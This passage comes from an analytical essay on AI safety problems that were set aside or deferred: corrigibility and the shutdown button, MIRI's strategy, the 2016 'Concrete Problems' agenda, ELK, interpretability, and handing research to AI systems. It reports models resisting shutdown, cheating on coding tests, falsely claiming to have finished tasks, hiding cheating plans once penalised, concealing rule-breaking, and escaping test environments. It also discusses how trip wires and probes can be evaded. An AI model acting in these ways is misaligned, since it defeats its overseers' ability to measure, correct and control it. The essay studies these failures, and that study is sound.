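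Soares and colleagues therefore examined a fix based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, called utility indifference, which recalculates the reward for every action. If someone presses the button after action *a*, the agent receives its shutdown score plus a correction:

f(a) = E[job score | no press, a] − E[shutdown score | press, a],

where E stands for the expected value. The correction makes the agent's expected score the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will never pay anything to change the chance of a press. But it now chooses its actions as if it were certain that no press will come, and this has two bad consequences.

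Suppose the agent is writing software for the cranes on a building site, and making the cranes stop when someone presses the button would take an extra minute. An agent that acts as if nobody will press it has no reason to spend that minute. The correction would make up for any loss, however large, so the agent prefers a tiny gain in its work to keeping the cranes under control, which breaks the condition about new agents.

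Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The agent builds the arm, as though pressing the button after the coin lands tails could prevent it from landing tails. A more powerful agent might plan to do something destructive whenever an outcome was worse than expected, so that people would shut it down.

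Soares and colleagues thought better reasoning about what would have happened otherwise might fix the second fault, and left the details to future work. That made corrigibility depend on decision theory, another unsolved problem on the agenda. They found the first fault harder because it seemed to come from the balancing itself. *Utility indifference*, an online reference page, describes a related version that is also flawed, and offers the rule of thumb that designers should never put a minus sign in front of a utility function.

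### Attempts since 2015

Soares and colleagues suspected that a solution might require giving up utility maximisation, though they did not know what could replace it. Much of the later work follows up this suspicion.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley published a more general proof of the difficulty in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains, he assumed, among other things, that an agent's preferences do not depend on which other options are available, that they are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and that it plans by working backwards from the end. Such an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it expects to do better by running, and to cause it if it expects to do better by stopping.

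Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. It would prefer a good morning's work to a bad one, and a good day's work to a bad one, but would have no preference between a morning's work and a day's. This differs from exact indifference. Even a tiny bonus for the longer or the shorter run would make an indifferent agent prefer that run, which would give it a reason to interfere with the button. The same bonus would not create a preference in an agent with incomplete preferences.

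In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley and four colleagues tried to train this into simple agents that collect coins in a small grid world. They reduced the reward whenever an agent kept choosing the same length of run, and the agents learned to vary the length at random while still collecting coins efficiently. This is encouraging, but a grid world is much simpler than an office full of AI agents. The result also doesn't settle whether such an agent would make the effort to ensure that its cranes obey the button.

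*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outrank another absolutely, so that no number of cups of coffee could make up for a death. The paper treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences that it must learn from signals. Soares and colleagues had argued that uncertainty about preferences is not enough by itself to make a machine accept correction. A machine built to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. An assistance game avoids this only if its designers correctly describe how the machine should learn.

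Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, instead propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system would have little reason to gather power for the long term, and if it gained access to its own off switch, it would shut itself down, alerting its developers that it had gained this access. The obvious danger is that it would manipulate people into shutting it down, though they argue that designers can overcome this.

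None of these proposals is a general solution, and the problem has become a practical one. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2026 that unfinished tasks cause some leading language models to resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a test for this resistance.

### From engineering to politics

MIRI had moved much of its effort away from this theory by 2017, when it began a more engineering-heavy programme. Its researchers wanted to find new foundations for AI systems that would be easier to align than those trained by gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments behind modern machine learning. They kept most of this work private.

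In a December 2020 statement in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. They gave up partly because alignment researchers are working to a deadline, so slow progress may be no better than none. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the project.

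Soares's verdict applied to the engineering programme, not agent foundations as a whole. MIRI's theorists were still publishing. Garrabrant had introduced Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that doesn't assume a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy was developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. In 2021 and 2022, MIRI kept its agent foundations team the same size without trying to expand it.

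In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He and his colleagues had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and after the release of ChatGPT they had found politicians and the public more willing to listen. Their main aim was an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. By December 2025 MIRI planned to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $2.3 million on research, a category that includes most of its governance work (MIRI, 2025). It still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research".

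### Waiting for enhanced humans

A footnote to Bourgon's announcement goes further and says that Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity "should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". In their view, people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), and the enhanced humans should then work out alignment.

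This is a deferral because both men still regard the problem as open and extremely important, and they name what is missing. It resembles Bostrom's proposal to leave eternal questions to more competent successors, except that Bostrom meant questions that could safely wait. It also fits the 2014 agenda, because enhanced humans would presumably keep human motives and so be safer than a machine to entrust with the corrigibility problem. Soares has added that it would be much easier to tell whether enhancement had succeeded than whether it was safe to go ahead with AI.

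But naming cleverer people as the missing tool doesn't explain why present methods fail at this problem, since cleverer people would help with almost any hard problem. Someone in 1975 could have said that Fermat's Last Theorem needed a cleverer mathematician. It turned out to need Frey's curve and Ribet's proof, after which Wiles could work on it without any enhancement to his intelligence.

Readers of the announcement also doubted that enhancement would come soon enough. One thought that selecting embryos over several generations could work but would take decades, and that editing genes for intelligence was not feasible. Another replied that scientists already knew of enough genetic variants to add about 30 IQ points in embryos. Even then, a child from an embryo edited in 2024 would be 25 in about 2050. In a MIRI poll in autumn 2023, its researchers' median estimate was that human-level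 AI was nine years away. Uploading might avoid the long childhood, but nobody can yet scan a brain finely enough, and a fast-running upload that copied and improved itself could be as dangerous as the AI it was meant to make safe.

When readers asked why MIRI didn't fund work on enhancement, one person, apparently on its staff, replied that it would probably make more sense to encourage others to do it. MIRI would then be waiting for enhancement without helping to develop it.

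Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart wrote in another footnote that policy work was useful in the short term but that MIRI had a greater advantage in research. She wanted more experiments and more technical work to support regulation, such as safety standards, and thought that experience in agent foundations could help supply the theory. Under her plan, MIRI would have continued doing research, though not necessarily on the shutdown problem.

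A commenter objected more directly, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the aether, and argued that these researchers' failure was weak evidence about whether alignment could be solved.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be solvable or out of reach, and that if it is solvable, each serious attempt has a 5% chance of finding the key idea. Fifteen independent attempts at a solvable problem would then all fail 46% of the time, so fifteen failures should raise the probability that alignment is out of reach only from 50% to 68%. The increase should be even smaller if the fifteen people think alike. These figures are made up, and a solution that exists might still arrive too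 late, which was MIRI's main worry. But the calculation makes it hard to justify confidence that unenhanced humans can't do the work. Another commenter, who had argued with MIRI since 2011, thought MIRI had once been overconfident about solving alignment quickly and was now probably overconfident about how hard it was.

### How the two deferrals compare

Only a few people now work on these problems, including the remaining researchers at MIRI, members of groups such as Dovetail, and academics such as Thornley. The table lists the theoretical work on the shutdown problem alongside the proposal to wait for enhanced humans.

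| Question | Shutdown problem | Waiting for enhanced humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing tool named? | Yes: a replacement for ordinary utility maximisation | Yes, but in terms that would fit any hard problem |
| 2. Anyone building it? | Yes, a few theorists | Perhaps, but not MIRI |
| 3. Return condition? | No | No: nobody has said how much enhancement is enough |
| 4. Problem on record at full strength? | Yes, as five conditions | Yes |
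| 5. Interim work relevant? | Yes, though mostly for simple or idealised agents | No: policy work may buy time but doesn't advance the theory |
| 6. Affordable wait? | Less so as AI agents become more capable | Only if a halt to AI development succeeds |

A handful of people have made slow progress on the shutdown problem. Since 2015, researchers have gone from asking which utility function would make an agent obey a shutdown button to asking whether an agent should have a utility function at all.

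The engineering programme of 2017 is harder to judge, because most of it remains private. MIRI feared that publishing such work could speed up dangerous AI, which is a serious reason for secrecy. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from telling which of Soares's three explanations for the failure is right, and a later group could spend another three years repeating the failure.

Soares and Yudkowsky could strengthen their case for deferral, without changing their minds about enhancement, by saying what result would persuade them that unenhanced researchers should try again. A theory of corrigibility as clear as logical induction would be an obvious candidate, since unenhanced researchers produced logical induction within two years of the agenda.

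## What happened to safety problems when language models took over

MIRI announced that it was setting its theoretical problems aside. Researchers who studied the safety of reinforcement-learning agents mostly made no announcement, because around 2020 the field lost interest in the kind of AI system they were studying. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had described five problems they thought were ready for experiments, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Much of the danger comes from what the robot's designers forget to include in its reward.

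After GPT-3, the leading developers instead started with a model that predicts text, then adjusted it to follow instructions. This was a change of paradigm in Kuhn's narrower sense of an example that researchers model their work on. AI researchers' main examples had been programs that learned to play Atari games and Go by themselves, and the new example was a program trained on much of the internet. This changed safety questions too, because a language model's training text includes a lot about vases, while an agent trained from scratch starts with no information that people care about them.

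But from 2024, developers used much more reinforcement learning, the earlier paradigm, to make language models better at coding and mathematics, and some of its old problems returned.

### The five problems after ten years

The dates in the third column are approximate, since nobody formally closed any of these lines of work.

| Problem, with the robot's version of it | Main proposals in 2016 | When work thinned out or changed | State in 2026 |
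|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects: it knocks over a vase to save time | Penalise the agent's impact on its surroundings | Thinned out after about 2022 | Agents still make changes nobody asked for, and developers mostly respond by limiting permissions |
| Reward hacking: it shuts its eyes so as to see no mess | Rewards that are harder to fool, and trip wires | Less prominent in the first years of language models, revived from 2024 | Common enough to spoil measurements |
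| Scalable oversight: it must act well although people rarely inspect its work | Learn from a few careful human judgements | Never thinned out, but the problem became harder | Open |
| Safe exploration: it tries putting a wet mop in a socket | Simulation, demonstrations, and limits on where the agent may experiment | Thinned out within AI safety after about 2020, continued in robotics | Back, as the problem of containing agents |
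| Distributional shift: it washes an office pet with soap | Detect unfamiliar situations and estimate one's own errors | Split into several topics with new names | Easier for ordinary inputs, open for unusual ones |

Work on side effects faded most clearly. Amodei and colleagues thought designers might penalise an agent for changing its surroundings, but found "change" hard to define. An agent that loses reward whenever its surroundings differ from their starting state will resist every change, including those that people make. Designers could instead compare the surroundings with how they would have been if the agent had done nothing, but a robot carrying a heavy box is dangerous if it suddenly does nothing.

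In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability, which penalises an agent for putting future states out of reach:

penalty = (1/N) · Σ max(0, R₀(s) − R(s)).

The sum runs over all N possible states. R(s) is how easily the agent can still reach state s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and R₀(s) is how easily it could have reached s if it had done nothing. Suppose a room has 100 possible arrangements, and the vase is whole in 50 of them. A robot that breaks the vase can no longer reach those 50, so it receives a penalty of 0.5. A robot that moves a chair receives no penalty, because it can move the chair back. Alexander Turner and colleagues later penalised any action that changed how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. This penalty also discourages the agent from gaining power.

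*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* cites eight papers on side effects from 2018 to 2022, but Turner's own series of articles on impact measures ends in June 2021. Some people doubted the approach from the start. Oliver Habryka, who recommended a grant for Turner, wrote that he and several other researchers expected it to make little progress on the core problems of alignment. Krakovna (2019) herself asked in a talk whether anyone needed to measure side effects, or whether agents could learn to avoid them from human feedback. Developers of language models in effect chose to rely on human feedback.

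Language-model agents only partly avoid making changes that users haven't authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change an agent made with the changes the user had authorised. Agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests made up 22% of the tasks but about 57% of the failures. For example, a user asks an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. The agents were instructed to ask when a request was ambiguous, but on such tasks they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. On the other tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

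The benchmark counts breaches of permission, many of which would do little harm. Still, researchers had more reason to drop the impact penalty than to drop the problem. Forwarding the wrong email changes very little by most measures, so an impact penalty might well miss it. The agent needs to know what the user wanted, and designers can't get that from a general formula for impact.

Other parts of the older work have returned in a practical form. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that check an agent's actions as it works. One, Progent, gives each action only the permissions it needs, and another, POLAR, blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

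These guards also bear on safe exploration, which Amodei and colleagues considered arguably the most studied of the five problems. Their example was a robot helicopter with a rule to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work if designers know everything that can go wrong, which Amodei and colleagues thought unlikely for an agent running a power grid. Language models made the problem seem less urgent because they learn mostly from examples of human writing, and learning from demonstrations was one of the remedies the group had proposed in 2016. Agents now learn by trial and error again, sometimes on computers connected to the outside world. In 2026 several agents got out of their test environments, and companies paused some of their work in response.

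For distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that often performs well in unfamiliar conditions and can detect when it is performing badly. Training on a very wide range of text has brought developers much closer to the first goal, but the second is harder. For example, an agent that picks one of Alice's two emails without asking has failed to detect that it lacks the information to choose. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained versions learned to ask when a contact's name was ambiguous.

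The term "scalable oversight" now refers to a harder problem than it did in 2016. Back then, people could judge a robot's work if they spent a few hours looking at it, but they couldn't do so for every training example. Amodei and colleagues suggested testing whether an agent rewarded on only 10% of its attempts could learn nearly as fast as one rewarded on all of them. Developers have since made this problem much more manageable by training a second model on a limited number of human judgements and having it score everything else. The current problem concerns work that people would misjudge however long they looked at it. Bowkis and colleagues write that there has been minimal progress on training agents to do such work reliably. Anyone who cites success on the 2016 problem as progress on today's is substituting an easier problem for a harder one.

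The imaginary robot used to illustrate these problems was also a limited guide to how they arise in practice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the problems with real cases and found aspects that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

### Reward hacking returns

Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, for several reasons. An agent usually can't observe its real goal, only signs of it, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn the reward by closing its eyes. A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once an agent pursues the measure itself. For example, if a designer notices that clean offices use more bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. An agent with a wide enough range of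 actions could also tamper with the sensor or program that computes its score.

A real example appeared the same year, when OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and it learned to drive in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. A language model that only predicts text has no such game to exploit, so the problem became less visible after 2020. It persisted because developers also trained models to earn high ratings from people, and the models learned to flatter them. The older form returned when developers began rewarding models for code that passes automatic tests. A model can pass by fixing the program or by finding out what the tests check and producing only that, and both earn the same reward if the tests don't distinguish between them.

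By 2026, cheating by models had made it hard even to measure what they could do. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimated task horizon of 11.3 hours for the model, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, but removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest would put the model roughly level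 with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. If task horizons double every four months, the 24-fold difference between these two estimates corresponds to about 18 months of progress, so anyone who wants to time a deferral by task horizons first has to decide how to score cheating.

Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Both figures come from the developers' own reports. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the testers chose tasks on which an honest model has to admit failure. Such tasks are useful for detecting cheating because a model can't pass the tests honestly.

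Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, its published document about the model's testing, includes a more encouraging result. Adding an instruction not to cheat lowered the model's cheating rate from 45% to 12.5%, while the same kind of instruction had lowered Opus 4.6's rate only from 45% to 37.5%. The sample was probably small, since every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, as it would be with 40 attempts. If the model can follow the instruction, it presumably understands what cheating is, yet it still cheats almost half the time without the instruction.

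However, agents don't take every shortcut they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments where agents worked. In one set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. In another set, agents saw documentation for a command that would return the full solution in more than 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues regard this as a lack of curiosity. It is weak evidence of honesty, because an agent that ignores unexpected information will miss opportunities to cheat as well as to do better. But it is evidence against the idea that these agents are constantly looking for the easiest route to a reward.

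The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers, so the attack seems to have come from an effort to score well. According to The Decoder, METR also wants independent investigators to find out whether misbehaviour like this can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs. A developer who knows which runs encouraged the behaviour can change them.

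Trip wires, a remedy that Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016, are now widely used. They are weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in place so that they notice when an agent exploits one. Impossible coding tasks work in much the same way. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable enough agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while still doing less obvious harm. METR has the same worry about GPT-5.6 Sol's successors, and said it might become more concerned if they misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour.

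OpenAI's researchers had already seen something like this in 2025. When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plans. A falling rate of detected reward hacking is therefore a poor return condition, or a poor sign of success, unless somebody can show that models haven't become better at hiding it.

The 2016 agenda did well by Lakatos's standard, because it correctly predicted how systems that did not yet exist would behave. But none of the ten possible remedies that Amodei and colleagues listed has stopped the problem, which they said seemed very difficult to solve fully.

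### Whether language models solved the problem of values

Many researchers once thought that telling an AI system what people value would be among the hardest parts of alignment. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued that language models had made much of this problem easy, and that people in AI safety were reluctant to admit it. If someone describes an action to GPT-4 and asks whether it is acceptable, the model usually answers as a sensible person would. Developers can therefore use a language model as the description of human values they had struggled to write down.

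One of Barnett's examples was a 2019 article by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov about household robots. They worried that a robot would break things while doing chores because its designers would forget to include obvious requirements in its reward. Barnett imagined that by 2029 someone would build a robot that cleans a room well, breaks no vases, respects ordinary moral rules and lets people switch it off. He thought this would solve much of the problem as the article described it. He also predicted that many people would reply that this had never been the hard part, and asked why so few of them had said so at the time.

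In a 2013 essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care", Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, argued that a superintelligent machine would understand human wishes and that the difficulty was making it act on them. Barnett replied that his claim was about specifying human values in a form that people could inspect and use, not about whether a machine would understand them. He thought that MIRI's researchers had also expected this specification to be hard, and that GPT-4 had made it much easier.

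Paul Christiano pointed to his writing from before 2020. He had expected AI systems to be good at predicting what people would approve of long before they became dangerous. He had worried instead about plans too clever for people to evaluate and about systems that behaved well only until they could get away with behaving badly. He admitted to a different mistake, expecting reinforcement learning over long tasks to matter sooner than it did. Given the return of reinforcement learning since 2024, he may have been less wrong about that than he thought.

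Shah conceded more. When he joined the field in 2017, he saw the problem as constructing a utility function for an AI system to maximise, which in hindsight he considered clearly wrong. By 2019 he had mostly stopped worrying about it. But he warned against judging researchers' views by papers they wrote for machine-learning conferences, where reviewers might reject any mention of general AI. His warning is fair, but it is also a reason to distrust the field's published record. If authors leave out the problem that worries them, nobody can later compare it with the one that researchers say they have solved, which is the purpose of the fourth of the six questions.

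Barnett also addressed the objection that a solution for housecleaning robots might fail for much more intelligent systems. He thought that a method that could make a robot reliably follow moral rules would probably still work for systems somewhat more capable than humans, though nobody has tested this. He agreed that distributional shift still looked hard and that other arguments for the difficulty of alignment might be right.

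Barnett seems right that one problem has largely gone away. Few people still try to write human values down as a formula, because developers no longer need one to build a useful system. But in their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein called for a system that could learn what people value and also detect what its examples leave unclear. Agents that forward one of Alice's two emails without asking don't meet the second requirement. A system may also learn what people want and still not act on it. Reward hacking in Opus 4.7 is an example, since the model cheats much less when someone tells it not to. Barnett's critics had predicted a difficulty of this kind, though they expected it mostly in far more capable systems.

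### Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers stated the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in its current form only after the field moved to large models. In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit Christiano had founded, explained the problem with a story about a diamond.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault fitted with machinery and a camera. To choose a plan, it predicts what the camera would show after each one. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond still seems to be there. But a thief could put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, and the video would look fine. If the system is good at prediction, its internal calculations probably represent the photograph and the theft, and its owners want access to that information.

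An obvious approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the system's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can train it on cases where they know the answer, but two quite different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates the information inside the system into ordinary language, while the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answer whenever the person would be right, so training data that people can label correctly can't separate them. Their answers differ when the thief holds up the photograph, because the second reporter then answers that the diamond is safe. Solving ELK means finding a training method that reliably produces the first kind of reporter.

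Christiano and his colleagues proposed methods and looked for any conceivable case in which each would produce the wrong reporter. They found such a case for every method they tried. In early 2022 they offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. They paid out $274,000, including 32 main prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, but no entry solved the problem.

Later experiments made more progress on easier versions of the problem. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for signs of truth inside language models without labelling any statements as true or false. They searched for a pattern of activity that behaved consistently, so that the probabilities it gave a statement and its negation added up to 1. Answers read from this pattern were, on average, about four percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers. But other patterns can be consistent in the same way. A year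 later, researchers at DeepMind added the opinion of an invented character called Alice to each question, and the method often found Alice's opinion instead of the truth.

In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to give systematically wrong answers to questions containing the name Bob. They trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity, using questions without Bob. When Bob was present, the best detector recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. This suggests that a model can represent the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. The method still requires questions whose answers people already know. The models had also learned only a simple pattern of error, and their training gave them no incentive to hide anything from the detector.

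Researchers at the Alignment Research Center took a more theoretical approach, trying to define formally what it means to explain a network's behaviour so they could tell when a familiar output had an unfamiliar cause. For example, if a video normally shows a diamond because a diamond is there, but once shows it because the camera is filming a photograph of one, an alarm should go off even though the picture is the same. They haven't yet made this work for large models.

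ELK therefore remains open in its original form, though it has fared better than most deferred problems. The ELK report explains exactly why the obvious method fails, and a small number of people are still looking for a replacement. The main danger is that researchers will substitute a different problem for it. They can present a paper on detecting what a model believes as work on latent knowledge without addressing the case in which people themselves are fooled, which was the reason for asking about the diamond.

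### Interpretability changes course

If researchers could read a network's internal calculations directly, they might not need a reporter. Sparse autoencoders, the most common form of sparse dictionary learning, seemed for a while to be the way to do it. An autoencoder takes a list of numbers **x** that describes a network's activity at some point, converts it into a much longer list **f** in which nearly every entry is zero, and tries to reconstruct the original from that. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

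‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term is the error in the reconstruction **x̂**. The second is a penalty for every active entry, scaled by λ. Researchers hope that each entry will then correspond to a single understandable feature, such as "French text" or "an error in the code".

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. They compared detectors built from sparse-autoencoder features with a much older tool, the linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the network's raw activity and classifies a request as harmful if the total is high enough. The linear probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request that were not in its training data. A detector using one feature could not fit the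 training examples. Detectors using several features could fit them, but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed roughly half of the gap.

The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The test covered only one practical task, and it suited probes because it provided the labelled examples they need. Sparse autoencoders might still help people find things they had not thought to look for, and the team found them useful for spotting faults in a dataset. But the test was fair and could have gone the other way, and few other research groups have published evidence against their own main method so plainly.

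Later in 2025 the same team adopted what it called a pragmatic approach. Arb Research describes pragmatic interpretability as using light tools, such as probes, on concrete safety problems and checking progress with measurable tasks, instead of trying to work out everything a network does. The larger ambition mattered for safety because someone who understands only the parts of a network that bear on known dangers can't rule out unknown ones. Supporters can say that the ambition was unrealistic and that they kept the goal. The team has deferred full reverse-engineering, but other groups still work on it.

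A result from April 2026 is more encouraging. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers examined episodes in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid what they had done. They found that internal features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes, even where the model's written reasoning left its intentions unclear. This is close to what people had hoped interpretability would do. The result is less decisive than DeepMind's comparison, because "concealment" is the researchers' label for a pattern of numbers, and the finding doesn't show whether a simple probe would have detected the same thing.

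Wentworth partly exempts interpretability from his criticism of the field. In the discussion of his essay, he wrote that interpretability might plausibly be on track to deal with the core problems of alignment if it had about ten times as much time as there seems to be. Leo Gao of OpenAI was more hopeful. He compared interpretability to language models in 2019, when nobody could tell whether GPT-2's story about unicorns was a first step towards general AI or a soon-forgotten amusement. On Wentworth's estimate, if AI systems will become dangerous in ten years, interpretability needs about a hundred. Researchers who accept that estimate have a reason to keep working on interpretability only if the work can be greatly shortened or somebody can slow AI development.

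## Handing the unsolved problems to AI systems

One way to fit a hundred years of interpretability research into ten would be to have AI systems do most of it. Some AI companies plan something similar for safety problems that people haven't solved. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The remaining problems are too hard for people, or would take them too long.
2. AI systems able to do alignment research will exist before AI systems that are too dangerous to build.
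3. Developers can make those research systems trustworthy enough with present methods.
4. People will be able to tell the systems' good research from their bad research, or won't need to.

The argument is that if all four are true, work on the hardest problems can wait until AI systems can do the research. But these problems have a deadline, unlike the questions Bostrom would leave to more competent successors, and one of them is how to make those AI systems safe.

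### Leike's proposal and OpenAI's Superalignment team

In March 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, used his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, to propose a "minimal viable product" for alignment. In business, the term means the simplest version of a product that customers can use. Leike meant an AI system just trustworthy enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. He wasn't sure that people could find a complete solution by themselves, and thought they might not need to. Alignment research had more ideas than people to pursue them, so a system that could do the work would let organisations use computing power to make progress.

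He set a modest standard for "trustworthy enough". The system wouldn't need access to the open internet. It also wouldn't have to tell people everything it knew about a topic, as long as it sometimes told them something helpful. On this view, people can begin without first solving eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use vast computing power to run its research. To make the first system safe, the team planned to develop ways to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, and to search automatically for bad behaviour. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models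 to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI said a solution would also have to include evidence that convinced other researchers.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the work, that the team never received it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left.

This is weak evidence about whether the plan would have worked, because OpenAI barely tried it. But it does show that the four premises leave out a condition. Somebody has to decide to run the AI system on alignment research, even though it will usually be able to do other profitable work too.

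### Too hard for people, or only too slow

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues mainly that people are too slow. Once AI systems do much of the research that makes AI more capable, safety research will fall behind if it still depends on a small number of people.

Carlsmith compares three routes to a safe superintelligence. People could work out how to build one by themselves. They could first build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers, and solve the rest with their help. Or they could first enhance human intelligence, as Soares and Yudkowsky prefer. Carlsmith points out that a safe superintelligence could do alignment research, so building a system that merely matches the best people can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence. Anyone who believes people could solve the whole problem by themselves should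 therefore believe they could build the AI researchers, and this route is probably faster.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much easier the AI researchers would be to build than superintelligence. A critic could argue that nearly all the difficulty of alignment lies in making the first AI researchers safe. Carlsmith doubts this because he expects superintelligence to bring additional problems.

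Whether people can check an AI system's solution depends largely on whether the problem would take them too long or is too hard for them. If they could solve it themselves in fifty years, they can probably recognise the answer when an AI system produces it in one. If the problem is beyond human ability, they may not recognise the answer at all. People have more reason to hand over a harder problem, but they are also less likely to be able to check the result.

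The evidence that the problems are too hard for people to solve is weak, since only a few people have worked on the hardest ones for long. Whether people are too slow depends on how much time they have, which companies and governments partly control. Carlsmith considers restraint in building more capable systems extremely important even if automated research succeeds, but he doubts that anyone will achieve very much of it. Someone who expected a long international pause would have less reason to accept the first premise.

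### Useful before dangerous

The second premise, which Carlsmith expects to hold, is that any AI system capable of escaping human control would also be capable of expert alignment research. Such a system would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself to make its own successors share its goals. So for at least a while before any loss of control, somebody would probably own a system that could do the research.

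It doesn't seem certain that AI systems will become good at alignment research before they can seize power. A large number of fast, ruthless systems might be able to seize power without being any good at alignment research, just as people have seized countries without understanding political philosophy. Even if the useful systems do come first, the gap could be a few weeks. Leike named a related drawback in 2022. A system that speeds up alignment research is probably very similar to one that speeds up AI research in general, so by the time it helps much with safety, it may already be speeding up progress in AI capabilities. He thought this would happen whether or not anyone worked on his proposal.

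AI systems can already do some alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested research agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to correct ten known faults in small public models. These faults included deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

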